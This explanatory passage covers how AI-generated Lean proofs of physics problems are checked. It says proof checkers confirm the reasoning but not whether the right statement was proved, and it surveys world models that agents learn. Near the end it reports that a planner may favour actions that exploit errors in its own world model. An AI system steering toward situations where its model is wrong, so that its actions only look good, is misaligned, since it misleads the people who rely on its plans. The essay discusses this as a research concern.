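Even when a computer can produce proofs easily, people still have to check what it has proved. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. The Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge had found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different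 argument.

For OpenAI's next big result, on the Yang-Mills equations of particle physics, five physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the right problem. They said publicly that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026). They didn't have to, since Lean had checked the reasoning, but Lean couldn't verify that the statement it checked was the right one.

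Ammann expects the same in engineering. As AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to examine those most carefully. The physicists could compare the code with an agreed problem, but a team that wants to prove a chatbot harmless would first have to define the problem.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make a model of the physical world more accurate either. AI can learn world models from data, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should build a simplified, checkable version alongside its predictive one and correct both as it gains experience. Earlier research showed how to measure the error between two such versions in some settings. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions don't make a world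 model safe to rely on, because errors can also enter through the sensors, the planning or later updates. A planner also tends to choose actions that look good in its model, so it may favor actions that lead to situations where the model is wrong.
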